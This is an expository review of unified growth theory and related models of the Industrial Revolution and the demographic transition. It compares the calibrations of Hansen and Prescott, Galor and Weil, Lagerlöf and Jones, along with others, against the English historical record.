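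Hansen and colleagues also ran the model with different plague shocks. Without any plagues, the simulated population was up to three times the recorded one between 1345 and 1645, and income was far too low. When they extended the shocks to 1620, to reflect the plagues that continued into the seventeenth century, income was still about right, but the simulated population was as little as a third of the recorded one between 1550 and 1750. They conclude that something besides plagues and the Malthusian response to income affected population in those two centuries. These runs do not test the date of the takeoff, because the path of S was built to cross the threshold in 1745.

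#### Why the date did not move

In Clark's series, English productivity peaked around 1445 and then fell a long way. Hansen and colleagues asked what would have happened if M had instead kept growing by 0.74 percent per period. With the same path for S, adoption still came in 1745, although one might expect more productive farms to keep workers on the land and delay the factories.

The threshold was very high around 1450 in both runs because wages were high. In the main run it came down quickly because productivity fell. In the alternative run productivity stayed high, but the population grew until income was back near 55, which also lowered the threshold. Three hundred years were enough for this. When income is 10 percent above normal, the population function adds about 6 percentage points to population growth over 25 years, and the additional people lower income by about 1.5 percent. At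 that pace, half the gap closes in about a century and more than four fifths in three centuries.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the landless process could hardly have been competitive in the fifteenth century, when farm productivity was at its peak. The high threshold around 1450 supports this, as long as S was not much higher then than in 1745. They also conclude that stagnation in farming over the next three centuries gave the new methods time to catch up. Their alternative run is evidence against this, because it has no such stagnation and gives the same date.

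The unchanged date also depends on how strongly the population responds to income. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that in England before industrialisation a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. The function Hansen and colleagues use implies about 20. If the response were as weak as estimated and land's share were still a quarter, half or more of an income gap from 1445 would remain in 1745. This would probably delay the date only by decades, since S grows by 10 percent per period after 1745 and would soon pass a somewhat higher threshold.

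The drop in productivity may be largely an error. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, Clark's figures imply that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, and Clark has since corrected an important mistake in the 2010 series that Hansen and colleagues used. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity from wages and population. If wages fall when the population grows and return to their old level when it shrinks, productivity has not changed. By 1630 England was back at almost the same combination of wages and population as in 1300. They therefore find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Their series also falls much less after 1450, so England may have been closer to the alternative run than to the main one.

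### A modern sector that runs on human capital

Hansen and Prescott's factories become more productive whether or not anyone is working in them. Lucas and Sáenz (2025), in *The Global Industrial Revolution*, remove this assumption. Their traditional process uses land and unskilled labour:

traditional output = M × T^(1 − β) × L^β

with β at 0.6. Their modern process uses people's skills:

modern output = S × (h + strength) × L

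Here h is human capital, meaning what children learn from their parents, and strength is an advantage men have in early industrial work. S is now a constant. Modern production becomes more productive only when h rises, which requires parents to spend time teaching their children.

At the start, h is one and men's strength adds another half. With S at 0.164, a man would produce 0.246 units in the modern process, while the last unit of labour on the land adds 0.455, so nobody uses the modern process. Parents are also too poor to spare time for teaching. Then farm productivity, M, starts to grow at a constant rate, and families become richer, although population growth offsets part of the gain. Once output from a given amount of labour is about 13 percent above its original level, mothers begin to teach their children, because parents value educated children for their own sake. Skills are useless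 in traditional farming, but they accumulate over generations until modern work pays better. Whether farm productivity grows fast enough relative to population to start this process depends on the parameter values.

Lucas and Sáenz calibrate the model to Britain between 1400 and 2000, with periods of 60 years. They choose the parameter values so that income stays flat until 1640, rises slowly until 1820 and then grows by 1.9 percent a year. Farm productivity is constant before 1640 and grows by 47.3 percent per period afterwards, or 0.65 percent a year. They also target the ratio of women to men in paid work in Britain in 2000. The model's good fit for income is therefore expected, and comparisons with facts they did not use are more informative.

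| | Simulation | British record |
|---|---|---|
| First use of modern production | 1880 | Around 1820 |
| Workers in traditional farming before 1820 | All of them | Below 60% in farming in the fifteenth century, below 40% by 1820 |
| Fertility before 1640 | At replacement level | Well above it |
| Fertility rises until | About 1820 | About 1820 |
| Fertility drops below replacement | About 60 years too early | |
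| Growth of human capital, 1880–2000 | 8-fold | 10-fold for years of schooling, over 4-fold for a broader index |

The delay until 1880 comes from the model's long periods, since 1820 is the last period in which everyone uses the traditional process. The gap in fertility arises because the model has no child deaths, whereas many children died in Britain, so parents needed more than two births to replace themselves.

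The error in farm employment is more serious. If more than 40 percent of British workers already had jobs outside farming in the fifteenth century, a large part of the move out of farming happened long before the takeoff. Lucas and Sáenz reply that traditional production is not the same as farming, since some work outside farming also relied on land and unskilled labour. They suggest that Britain's low share of workers in farming may reflect its role as the pioneer of industrialization, which their model does not cover. From 1880 onward, the simulated decline runs almost parallel to the recorded one.

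Lucas and Sáenz also compare the British simulation with about 140 countries in 2000 at the same levels of income. The simulation reproduces the tendency of women's paid work to fall and then rise as countries grow richer, because mothers in the model first leave farm work to teach their children and later take modern jobs. It does much worse on fertility in poor countries, where it predicts small families getting larger but actual families are large and getting smaller. Many poor countries also have more schooling than it predicts. They attribute the difference in population growth between poor countries today and pre-industrial Britain to better public health, nutrition and sanitation.

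This model no longer assumes productivity growth in the modern sector, but it does assume growth in farming. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates support the timing fairly well, since they date the start of productivity growth to 1600. But they put that growth at 2 percent per decade, less than a third of the 0.65 percent a year that Lucas and Sáenz need. The model also does not explain why farming began to improve in 1640 after centuries without progress.

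### Progress from outside the model

The main complaint about this whole family of models is that they don't explain technological progress. Mokyr and Voth (2009), in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, object that in Hansen and Prescott's account technology "just happens". An industrial revolution is then inevitable, and they argue that it depends only on the difference between the two growth rates, 3.2 and 52 percent per generation. The difference does not in fact affect adoption, because the threshold is constant, but the model does leave the growth of S unexplained. It attributes Britain's industrialisation to a long improvement in landless production without explaining why that improvement occurred.

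Hansen and colleagues answer that their model is about the consequences of technological progress, whereas others, such as Galor and Weil, try to explain progress itself. This division of labour is reasonable, and the consequences are not obvious. In the model, living standards can stagnate for centuries and then take off while both technologies improve at constant rates. The absence of a burst of invention in the eighteenth century would therefore not show that technology was unimportant. But the model does not explain why technology improves, so it cannot rule out Jones's account, in which a growing population makes technology improve, since S could be rising for that reason.

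Mokyr and Voth's second objection is empirical. When British growth sped up, farming and industry both became more productive, by some measures at similar rates, whereas in the model one process improves far faster than the other. This objection is weakened by the fact that the two processes do not correspond neatly to farming and industry. A farm that uses a steam-powered threshing machine, for example, produces partly with coal and iron. Mokyr and Voth also note that a model of a single economy cannot predict which country would industrialise first. Hansen and Prescott suggest that institutions and policy may have made the difference between England and China, since a government that obstructs new methods keeps S low, but they do not model this.

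The central claim, that land's declining role in production mattered, has better support. Bouscasse and colleagues let the weight of land in production change when they estimate English productivity after 1760. Land rents rose only modestly while labour and capital grew enormously, which implies that production depended less and less on land. They attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to this change, and less to faster productivity growth. When they hold land's weight constant, they estimate a much larger jump in productivity in 1810. They argue that land's weight fell because steam power ended the need for land to supply energy.

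#### A version in which inventors choose

Stern, Pezzey and Lu (2020), in *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, turn the point about energy into a model that explains some of the progress. Their "Malthus" sector burns wood and their "Solow" sector burns coal, and neither has a built-in productivity advantage. Inventors develop machines for the sector where a new machine earns more.

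The supply of wood is fixed because it grows on land, while users can buy any amount of coal at a constant price. As the population grows, wood becomes scarce and expensive, and people switch to goods made with coal. This expands the market for coal-using machines, so inventors work on improving them, and the improved machines expand the market further. The effect resembles faster growth of S, but it comes from inventors responding to prices.

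The British record fits this description reasonably well. Firewood and charcoal provided about 80 percent of fuel (excluding food and fodder) in England and Wales in 1560, about 25 percent in 1700 and practically none by 1850. Charcoal prices rose steeply from the early seventeenth to the late eighteenth century, while coal prices changed little. Coal use grew 700-fold between 1560 and 1900.

Stern and colleagues simulate the years from 1560 to 1900 in 20-year steps. They take several parameter values from other research and choose the remaining four to match six facts about Britain. Letting invention be easier in one sector than in the other hardly improved the fit, which weakens the case for Hansen and Prescott's assumption that the modern process improves much faster from the start.

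In Stern and colleagues' counterfactual runs, the Industrial Revolution comes later if wood is more plentiful, coal is more expensive, people initially know less about coal-using machines, or the population grows more slowly. If wood is plentiful and the population also grows slowly, inventors keep working on wood-burning machines and the Industrial Revolution never happens. That can happen only if goods made with wood and goods made with coal are very close substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 3.81. At that threshold, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of one good cuts its relative use by 3.81 percent. Stern and colleagues set the elasticity at 4, near an estimate for Sweden.

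In this version, population growth is again a cause of the takeoff, mainly because it makes wood scarce. Stern and colleagues compare the mechanism to Boserup's. But they take British population figures from the historical record, so higher income does not lead to more children in the model, and they do not explain the long Malthusian stagnation. They also assume a constant coal price, based on the observation that improvements in mining kept pace with the exhaustion of easily reached seams, but the model does not explain those improvements.

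Historians disagree about whether coal was essential. Clark and the economist David Jacks argue that Britain could have imported Baltic wood at about twice the cost of coal, and that the loss would have been modest because coal was a small part of national income. Stern and colleagues object that this calculation ignores the effect of scarcity on invention. If expensive wood led inventors to design machines that used coal, and those machines made further inventions worthwhile, coal's share of income in any one year understates what Britain would have lost without it.

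## The view that education and family size were decisive

Neither Stern and colleagues nor Hansen and Prescott explain why parents began to have smaller families just as they could afford larger ones. Jones attributes this to the rising value of parents' time. In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997), Galor and Weil propose that when technology changes quickly, educated children do much better than uneducated ones, so parents have fewer children and teach each of them more. A better-educated population then improves technology even faster.

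### Why fast change makes schooling worthwhile

The idea comes from the economist Theodore Schultz. Where farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. When new methods keep arriving, the parents' experience goes out of date, and people who can judge an unfamiliar technique have an advantage. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig later found this pattern in India during the green revolution, when new farming technology raised the return to schooling and more children enrolled.

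Galor and Weil write a child's human capital as h(e, g), where e is education and g now stands for the growth of technology over a generation. Education raises h. Faster technological growth makes old skills obsolete and so lowers h, but by less for educated people.

Parents care about their own consumption and about the combined earning power of their children. Each child takes up a fraction τ of a parent's time, plus e for teaching. With a given amount of time for children, a parent can therefore have

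n = time for children ÷ (τ + e)

children, whose combined human capital is

n × h = time for children × h(e, g) ÷ (τ + e).

Parents choose the level of education that maximizes h ÷ (τ + e). Income does not appear in this expression, so rich and poor parents choose the same level, and only faster technical change makes them choose more. If the rate of technical change, g, is below a certain threshold, they choose none.

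Income affects how much time parents have for children. Poor parents work until they have earned their subsistence, c̄, and spend the rest of their time on children. If z is what they would earn by working all the time, the fraction of their time left for children is 1 − c̄ ÷ z. This fraction rises with income until it reaches a ceiling, then stays there. Higher income alone therefore never reduces births in this model, whereas in Jones's model births fall as wages rise beyond a certain level.

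### Through three regimes

Two equations complete the model. Income per worker is

z = h^β × (A × T ÷ L)^(1 − β)

so technology, A, works like additional land. Its growth rate depends on education and on the number of people:

g = g(e, L).

In Galor and Weil's Malthusian regime, the population is small, technology improves slowly and parents do not educate their children. Better technology increases the population and leaves income per person unchanged. But each increase in population speeds up technological progress a little, until some education becomes worthwhile.

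Education and technology then reinforce each other. For a while, families also grow larger, because parents are still poor and every rise in income gives them more time for children. Income and population grow together in this post-Malthusian regime. This regime ends when the time parents spend on children reaches its maximum. After that, they can teach each child more only by having fewer, so population growth falls and the modern growth regime begins.

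Western Europe went through a similar sequence. Output grew by 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6 percent between 1700 and 1820, and in both periods population growth absorbed about two thirds of the increase. The share was 40 percent from 1820 to 1870 and 20 percent from 1929 to 1990.

When the population is of intermediate size, the equations allow two stable outcomes, one with no education and one with a lot. An economy that starts without education stays that way until the population is large enough for that outcome to disappear. Galor (2025), in *Unified Growth Theory*, uses this to explain how economies could escape stagnation without a large shock. Stagnation must have been stable, since incomes returned to normal after every plague and every invention. An economy should leave a stable state only after a large shock, yet productivity rose gradually during the Industrial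 Revolution. In the theory, centuries of slow population growth eventually remove the stable state.

### Lagerlöf's simulation

Galor and Weil analysed their model with diagrams and specified only the general shape of its main functions. Lagerlöf had to supply formulas before he could simulate it. For human capital he chose

h = (e + ρτ) ÷ (e + ρτ + g)

where ρ is the fraction of ordinary child care that also builds skills. If technology never changes, h equals one even without any teaching. The education that parents choose is then

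e = √(g × τ × (1 − ρ)) − ρτ

or zero if this is negative. The table uses Lagerlöf's parameter values to show what a child gains when a parent spends 7.5 percent of their time on teaching.

| Growth of technology per generation | h without teaching | h with teaching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (start of the simulation) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 11% |
| 96% (education begins) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 47% |
| 236% (modern growth) | 0.053 | 0.081 | 52% |

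This much teaching increases the time a child takes by half, from 15 to 22.5 percent of a parent's time. The teaching is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 50 percent, which happens only in the last row. These growth rates look enormous because technology acts like land, whose exponent is only 0.4. Technology growth of 236 percent per generation raises the output of a constant population by 62 percent, or 2.4 percent a year.

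For technology, Lagerlöf chose

g = (e + ρτ) × a(L)

where a(L) rises in proportion to population until it reaches a ceiling.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a period | 20 years | One generation |
| Exponent on labour, β | 0.6 | Hansen and Prescott |
| Basic cost of a child, τ | 0.15 of a parent's time | American spending on children |
| Education under modern growth | 0.075 of a parent's time | American spending on education as a share of output |
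| Income growth under modern growth | 2.4% a year | Hansen and Prescott |
| Skill-building fraction of child care, ρ | 0.879 | Solved from the two modern targets |
| Ceiling on a(L) | 11.42 | Solved from the two modern targets |
| Maximum time for children | 0.225 | Keeps the modern population constant |
| Initial population | 5% of the level at which education begins | Gives about 600 years of stagnation |

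The simulated economy passes through the regimes in the right order. Population and technology speed up together, and then population growth falls while technology keeps accelerating. Income per worker grows slowly for a long time after technology starts to accelerate, because the growing population leaves less land for each worker. Education begins at about the time population growth starts to decline.

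The simulation's main success is the rise and fall of population growth, which results from the parents' decisions, whereas Lagerlöf chose the modern growth rates in advance. The simulated stagnation is less convincing, because the population has to grow twentyfold within about 600 years for education to begin. In Kremer's series, world population grew only 2.5-fold between 1300 and 1800.

#### Population cycles that fade

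In Lagerlöf's simulation, the population also swings up and down on its own, and the swings die out as modern growth begins. Galor and Weil had not mentioned such swings, and expected the Malthusian economy to return to normal after a disturbance.

The swings arise because births depend on what parents have left after subsistence. Suppose technology stands still and the population is 10 percent above the replacement level, at which parents just replace themselves. Income is then about 4 percent lower than at the replacement level, which brings parents so close to subsistence that the next generation is 14 percent below the replacement level. That generation has plenty of land and therefore large families, so the population rises to 15 percent above the replacement level and then falls to 22 percent below it. Under modern growth, income is far above subsistence and no longer affects births,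 so the swings stop.

Lagerlöf tested whether the cycles arose only because every adult in the model lived for one period, and found that they persisted when some adults lived longer. They disappeared when he raised the basic share of a parent's time needed for each child from 15 to 28 percent. This change also lowered the peak rate of population growth but otherwise made little difference. He defends the cycles as realistic because European population growth fluctuated far more before industrialisation than it does in rich countries today, and because epidemics are probably deadlier in overcrowded societies.

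But the cycles require births to respond far more strongly to income than Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for pre-industrial England. In Lagerlöf's Malthusian economy, a 1 or 2 percent rise in income speeds up population growth as much as a doubling does in their estimates. If the response were close to the English estimate, the population would return to normal slowly, without overshooting, so the historical fluctuations probably had other causes.

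### What population starts and education continues

In Jones's model, population drives technology in every era, and if it stopped growing, the growth of ideas would gradually fade. In Galor and Weil's model, population growth is needed mainly to make technology advance fast enough for education to be worthwhile. In Lagerlöf's version of their model, additional people no longer speed up technology once the population is 57 percent above the level at which education begins. From then on, income grows by 2.4 percent a year indefinitely if population and education stay constant.

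This difference depends on the assumption that percentage gains in technology get no harder to find as ideas accumulate. In Lagerlöf's equation, the growth rate of technology does not depend on how much people already know, which corresponds to a φ of one in Jones's idea equation. With Jones's φ of 1/2, that rate would fall over time in a constant population. More education could offset this for a while, but parents have only so much time to teach. The claim that education can sustain growth without a growing population therefore depends on the same assumption.

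Galor and Weil also considered a version in which the return to education depends on the level of technology instead of its growth rate. In that version, even an economy with a constant population would eventually take off, once technology had advanced enough to make education worthwhile. They preferred the original version because the alternative assumes that new technology has favoured skilled workers throughout history, whereas parts of the Industrial Revolution had the opposite effect.

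Lagerlöf's parameter values imply that education more than doubles modern income growth, but that the economy would escape stagnation without it. If parents could never teach their children, technology would still grow by 151 percent per generation once the population was large enough, while the population could grow by at most 50 percent. Income would therefore rise by about 1 percent a year and population by 2 percent. With education, income rises by 2.4 percent a year and the population is constant. Slightly more than half of the difference in income growth comes from smaller families, and the rest from faster invention.

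Galor's 2025 restatement also describes a way for the process to start without a large population, based on his work with Omer Moav. In this account, parents inclined to educate their children had richer children, who in a Malthusian economy could raise more children of their own. The inclination spread over the generations, through upbringing or inheritance, and sped up technological progress. Galor cites records of nearly half a million descendants of the European settlers of Quebec between 1608 and 1800. After four generations, founders with moderately sized families had the most descendants, and their children were more likely to survive, marry and learn to read. The records support the claim about descendants, but one cannot tell from them whether such changes were ever large enough to affect the pace of invention.

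### A calibration for England

In *The empirics of economic growth over time and across nations*, Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde (2022) fit a related model to England from 1700 onward. It adds physical capital, which Galor and Weil left out. Unskilled workers produce goods with land, and skilled workers produce them with machines and buildings. Young adults divide their income between their own education, children and savings. As savings and productivity grow, skilled workers get more and better equipment and their wages rise, until education becomes worthwhile and births fall.

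Before that point, productivity grows at constant rates that do not depend on population, so the trigger in Galor and Weil's model is missing. Cervellati and colleagues also found that more skills and capital alone could not make income accelerate as much as it did. They therefore assumed that education speeds up productivity growth, and chose the strength of this effect to match English growth rates.

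| Feature of England | Used as a target? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Population and income in 1860 relative to 1700 | Yes | Fits approximately |
| Fall in births beginning in 1880 | Yes | Fits |
| Income growth peaking at 2.25% a year and settling at 1% | Yes | Fits |
| Average years of schooling | Only the starting date | Rises much as recorded |
| Primary school enrolment | No | Rises considerably earlier than education in the model |
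| Capital per person | No | Declines slowly before 1880 and rises afterwards, broadly as recorded |
| Capital's share of income | No | Rises moderately, as recorded |

The model's good match for income is weak evidence for the theory, because the model was calibrated to match the main features of income's path. Capital is a better test, and the model matches it fairly well. For schooling, Cervellati and colleagues chose the starting date and set the maximum at 14 years, so only the shape of the rise between those points is informative.

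Unlike earlier versions, the model also implies that income growth temporarily rises above its long-run rate. After births begin to fall, people rapidly build up skills and capital, and growth slows again when this one-time expansion ends. Part of the recent slowdown in rich countries could therefore be the last stage of the takeoff.

### Child deaths and productivity

None of these simulations separates the effect of technology on births from the effect of falling child mortality. Bar and Leukhina (2006), in *Demographic Transition and Industrial Revolution*, tried to do so for England between 1650 and 1950. They combined Hansen and Prescott's two processes with parents who decide how many children to have and how much land and capital to leave each one. They then ran the model with the historical changes in productivity alone, in child mortality alone, and in both together.

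In Bar and Leukhina's model, falling child mortality accounted for 59 percent of the fall in the birth rate, and rising productivity for 73 percent of the increase in output per person. Productivity had hardly any effect on births, and mortality mattered little for anything except population. When only mortality changed, workers and capital eventually left the land-using process, but so slowly that it would still produce as much as 10 percent of output in 2400.

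These results are a problem for the view that technology reduced family size, but they do not directly refute it, because the model leaves out education and so faster technical change cannot make education more valuable. Bar and Leukhina note that Galor and Weil's mechanism would appear in their framework as technical change combined with a rising cost of raising children. Their simulations do not include a rise in that cost due to schooling.

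The two theories also explain different things. If more children survive, parents need fewer births to reach the same family size, so the birth rate can fall without population growth slowing. Galor and Weil's n is the number of surviving children, and a fall in n stopped population growth from absorbing the gains from technology.

The timing does not clearly support the mortality explanation either. English births fell steadily from 1870 to 1930. Death rates between the ages of 5 and 25 started to decline in the middle of the nineteenth century, but the sustained decline among children under five began about three decades later, when births were already falling.

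### Did schooling come too late?

According to Bar and Leukhina, English output per person took off at the beginning of the nineteenth century. Fertility, however, kept rising until 1871. English people born between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, those born in the early 1850s averaged 5.2, and those born around 1900 averaged 9.1. Education and smaller families arrived two generations after the takeoff, which suggests that they did not cause it.

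Evidence on wages also suggests that educated workers were not in short supply. A shortage should have raised their pay relative to that of other workers. Cervellati and colleagues cite van Zanden, who found no marked increase in this skill premium in Western Europe before growth accelerated, and Betrán and Pons, who found a decline in the late nineteenth century.

Galor replies that the theory allows for a delay. In early industrialisation, the demand for education was modest and rising income had the stronger effect, so parents had more children and also educated them more. They cut family size only as technological progress continued to accelerate. The English figures fit this order of events. Schooling more than doubled between the generations born in the early 1800s and the early 1850s, while fertility was still rising. Annual births per thousand women of childbearing age then fell by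 29 percent, from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Lagerlöf's simulation does not clearly reproduce the period in which schooling and fertility rose together, since its population growth starts to decline at about the time education begins.

This reply preserves the theory by limiting what education explains. English growth could begin before mass schooling because population had already sped up technological progress, and education would then explain why growth was later strong and lasting.

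Cervellati and colleagues answer the argument about wages with a model in which more capital increases the demand for skilled workers while more education increases the supply, so the extra pay for skill (the premium) does not have to rise. They recalibrated the model so that education starts to expand in 1920 and compared the resulting premium with that of American college and high school graduates. In both cases the premium first fell and later recovered. The wage evidence is therefore not a decisive objection to the theory, but it cannot confirm the theory either, because the model allows the premium to move in either direction.

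Years of schooling may also be the wrong measure. Foreman-Peck and Zhou (2021), in *Fertility Versus Productivity*, argue that human capital in England had been building up long before living standards rose visibly. In their account, the gains at first mostly supported a larger population, and wages rose only when productivity began to outweigh the shortage of land. Births fell later, as the cost of raising children went up. Galor also cites a study of steam engines by de Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf as evidence that early English industry already needed skilled workers. If those workers learned their trade on the job, school records would not show their skills. But this defence departs from Galor and Weil's model, in which parents start to educate their children only once technology is changing fast.

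The trade-off between family size and education has broader support. Galor lists studies from Germany, France, Ireland, China, England and the United States in which families or regions with fewer children educated them more. But France is harder to explain, because fertility began to fall there in the middle of the eighteenth century, nearly a hundred years before it fell in the rest of Western Europe. Galor attributes the early decline to culture and the steeper one after 1870 mainly to technology. Small families could evidently become common without an industrial demand for education, and France was not the first country to industrialise despite its early fall in fertility.

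The 2025 Nobel prize in economics went to Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt and Joel Mokyr for their explanations of growth through innovation. Galor argued in 2026 that their theories apply mainly to advanced economies that develop new technology themselves. In most societies, he holds, the start of modern growth depended more on education, falling fertility and social adaptation than on new inventions. This is more plausible for countries that industrialised late than for England, because latecomers could import machines but still needed people able to use them. But the 1997 model fits those countries less well, as Galor and Weil acknowledged. A country that imports its technology does not need a large population to set off technical change, and imported medicine can make its population grow faster than Europe's ever did.

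## Which parameters set the date of the takeoff

In Hansen and Prescott's model, the takeoff comes when the productivity of a production process that uses no land crosses a threshold, so the date depends on how productive that process was at the start and how fast it improved. In Jones's model, the date depends on the feedback between population and ideas, and nearly every parameter affects it. A short formula derived from his equations shows roughly how much each parameter matters. The figures calculated with it below are illustrative because the formula only approximates his simulation.

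### A formula for the wait

Suppose that income stays exactly constant until the takeoff. Output per worker is A^σ × (T ÷ L)^(1 − β), so the stock of ideas then has to keep pace with the number of people, N, in this way:

A = constant × N^((1 − β) ÷ σ)

With Jones's values the exponent is 1/3, which means that eight times as many people need twice as many ideas. Population grows three times as fast as ideas, and ideas grow at the rate δ × (πN)^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ). Putting the expression for A into that rate gives

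growth of population = constant × N^B, where B = λ − (1 − φ)(1 − β) ÷ σ.

The first term in B is the benefit of having more people to search. The second term lowers B when φ is below one, because a larger population with the same income already has a larger stock of ideas, and the same amount of searching adds a smaller percentage to it. Together the two terms equal (1 − φ) × θ ÷ σ, so with φ below one, B is positive exactly when θ is. With Jones's values, B is again 0.58.

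When B is positive, N^(−B) falls by the same amount every year, and population would become infinite on the date when it reached zero. That happens after

wait = 1 ÷ (B × initial growth rate of population).

Population never becomes infinite, because birth rates have a ceiling. But the date when the formula makes it infinite is a fair approximation of the takeoff date, because population growth in the formula reaches 2 percent a year only 86 years earlier.

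For Jones's economy in 25,000 BC, the formula gives a wait of roughly 20,000 to 22,000 years, which corresponds to initial population growth of about 0.008 percent a year. The simulation takes about 27,000 years, most likely because income in it has to rise, if only slowly, as population growth speeds up. With land's share at one third, each 1 percent rise in income uses up ideas that could have supported 3 percent more people. A rise in income of only 6 percent over 10,000 years would cut initial population growth from 0.008 to 0.0062 percent a year, and at that rate the wait is between 27,000 and 28,000 years.

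The real population grew more slowly still, at 0.0031 percent a year after 25,000 BC by Kremer's figures. Starting from that date and growth rate, with B at 0.58, the takeoff comes 55,000 years later, around AD 30,000. For a takeoff near the historical date, either B has to be larger, as in Kremer's estimates, or searching has to become more productive over time.

### What moves the date

The initial growth rate in the formula is itself

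σ ÷ (1 − β) × δ × (πN)^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ),

so anything that makes the first searchers less productive lengthens the wait in proportion. The table starts from a wait of 27,000 years and changes one thing at a time. The last five rows keep the initial growth rate the same, which in practice means adjusting δ to offset the change.

| Change | Wait multiplied by | New wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of search, δ, halved | 2 | 54,000 |
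| Innovation share, π, halved for all time | 1.7 | 45,000 |
| Initial population halved, same income | 1.5 | 40,000 |
| λ lowered from 3/4 to 1/2 | 1.75 | 47,000 |
| φ lowered from 1/2 to 0 | 1.4 | 38,000 |
| φ lowered from 1/2 to −1 | 7 | 189,000 |
| φ lowered from 1/2 to −1.25 | infinite | no takeoff |
| Land share lowered from 1/3 to 1/10 | 0.83 | 22,500 |

Halving the innovation share delays the takeoff less than halving δ does, because the remaining inventors duplicate each other's work less. Halving the population delays it even less, because half as many people need a smaller stock of ideas to reach the same income, and each discovery adds a larger percentage to a smaller stock. Moderate changes in φ near Jones's value move the date by some thousands of years, but the wait grows without limit as φ moves B toward zero.

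Half of the wait for the takeoff is over by the time the growth rate has doubled. With B at 0.58, the growth rate doubles when the population reaches 3.3 times its initial size. In an economy that takes off after 27,000 years, the population takes the first 13,500 years to grow from 3.3 million to 11 million. The date of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on conditions in the Stone Age, which are the conditions economists know least about.

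A late change can affect only the time remaining before the infinite date. The next table shows what happens if the innovation share halves permanently in a given year, in an economy that would otherwise have reached the infinite date in 2000.

| Year of the change | Years left without it | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 BC | 27,000 | 18,400 |
| AD 1 | 2,000 | 1,360 |
| 1500 | 500 | 340 |
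| 1800 | 200 | 140 |

Doubling the share in 1500 would make the takeoff come about 200 years earlier. If patent laws, universities or religious censorship in early modern Europe changed the share this much, they could have determined the century of the takeoff. They could not have moved it by thousands of years, because the economy was already so close to takeoff.

### How much the innovation share had to rise

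In his second exercise, Jones lets the innovation share vary over time. He chooses its path, along with a series of productivity shocks, so that the simulated population exactly matches the recorded one. He needs the shocks because people in the model never forget ideas, so slower invention alone could not make the population shrink as it did after the Black Death.

In this economy, people in the twentieth century find about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year as people did at the start. Jones splits this increase into three factors that multiply together: about 245 for the higher innovation share, 108 for the larger population and 4 for the larger stock of earlier ideas. Because λ is 3/4, the innovation share and the population have to grow by more than their factors. The innovation share has to become about 1,500 times as high to multiply new ideas by 245. The population has to become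 about 510 times as large to multiply them by 108, and world population grew by roughly 510 times between 25,000 BC and the early twentieth century.

Jones concludes that the rise in the share of output paid to inventors was arguably the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth, and he connects it with better institutions, such as property rights. In a counterfactual without the share's twentieth-century rise, the takeoff comes more than 300 years later. A change after 1900 can delay the takeoff, even though Britain's began around 1800, because Jones models the whole world, and most of the rise in the world's average income came in the twentieth century. The formula also suggests a delay of about this size for a large fall in the share. If the takeoff is a century away, cutting the share to about a sixth of its value lengthens the wait to four centuries.

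However, the population record can determine only the product δ × π^λ, so the factor of 245 includes everything that made searching more productive other than growth in the population and in the stock of earlier ideas. Writing, printing, literacy, better communication between distant places and better nutrition in childhood would all raise it. Given the other parameter values, the exercise is good evidence that searching became much more productive over time. The claim that payment for inventors was responsible needs separate evidence.

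The split also depends on λ. The population record largely fixes how many ideas people must have found, so with a higher λ, population explains more and the innovation share explains less. The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ, with the same total and the same factor of 4 for earlier ideas.

| λ | Factor for people | Factor for the innovation share | Required rise in the share |
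|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 23 | 1,170 | 1.4 million-fold |
| 3/4 (Jones) | 108 | 245 | 1,500-fold |
| 1 | 510 | 51 | 51-fold |
| 6/5 (Kremer) | 1,790 | 15 | 9-fold |

The two factors, population and the innovation share, are equal when λ is about 0.82, a little above Jones's round figure of 3/4. With λ at 1, population is ten times as important as the innovation share. The lowest value of λ can be ruled out because it implies that the share rose 1.4 million-fold. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, at most one person in 1.4 million could have been searching for ideas at the start, or two or three people in the entire world. Even with λ at 3/4, there could have been no more than about 2,200 full-time equivalents among 3.34 million people. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Koppl and colleagues that early invention was mostly tinkering in the course of ordinary work, and it favours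 a higher λ.

### Modern estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find

Jones set φ at 1/2 without measuring it, but he later helped to measure something very close to it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared productivity growth in the United States with the amount of research behind it. They measured the output of research by the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. To measure the input, they divided spending on research and development and other intellectual products, such as software, by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

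Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, this effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. Growth per researcher, which Bloom and colleagues call research productivity, therefore fell by a factor of 41. It halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

Jones's earlier parameter values do not come close to reproducing this. With λ at 3/4, 23 times as many researchers should have multiplied growth by about 10. Productivity roughly tripled over the period, so with φ at 1/2 the larger stock of ideas should have divided growth by 1.7. Growth should therefore have risen about sixfold.

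To describe the decline, Bloom and colleagues use an equation in which λ is one:

growth of A = constant × researchers ÷ A^D.

They call the exponent β, but this report calls it D to avoid confusion with the exponent on labour. D measures how quickly growth gets harder to achieve as technology advances. It equals 1 − φ in Jones's notation if A stands for productivity itself, so that σ is one. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while total factor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year, and the ratio of the two gives a D above three. The 2017 version of the paper puts D at 3.4. The central estimate in the journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), was 3.1, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

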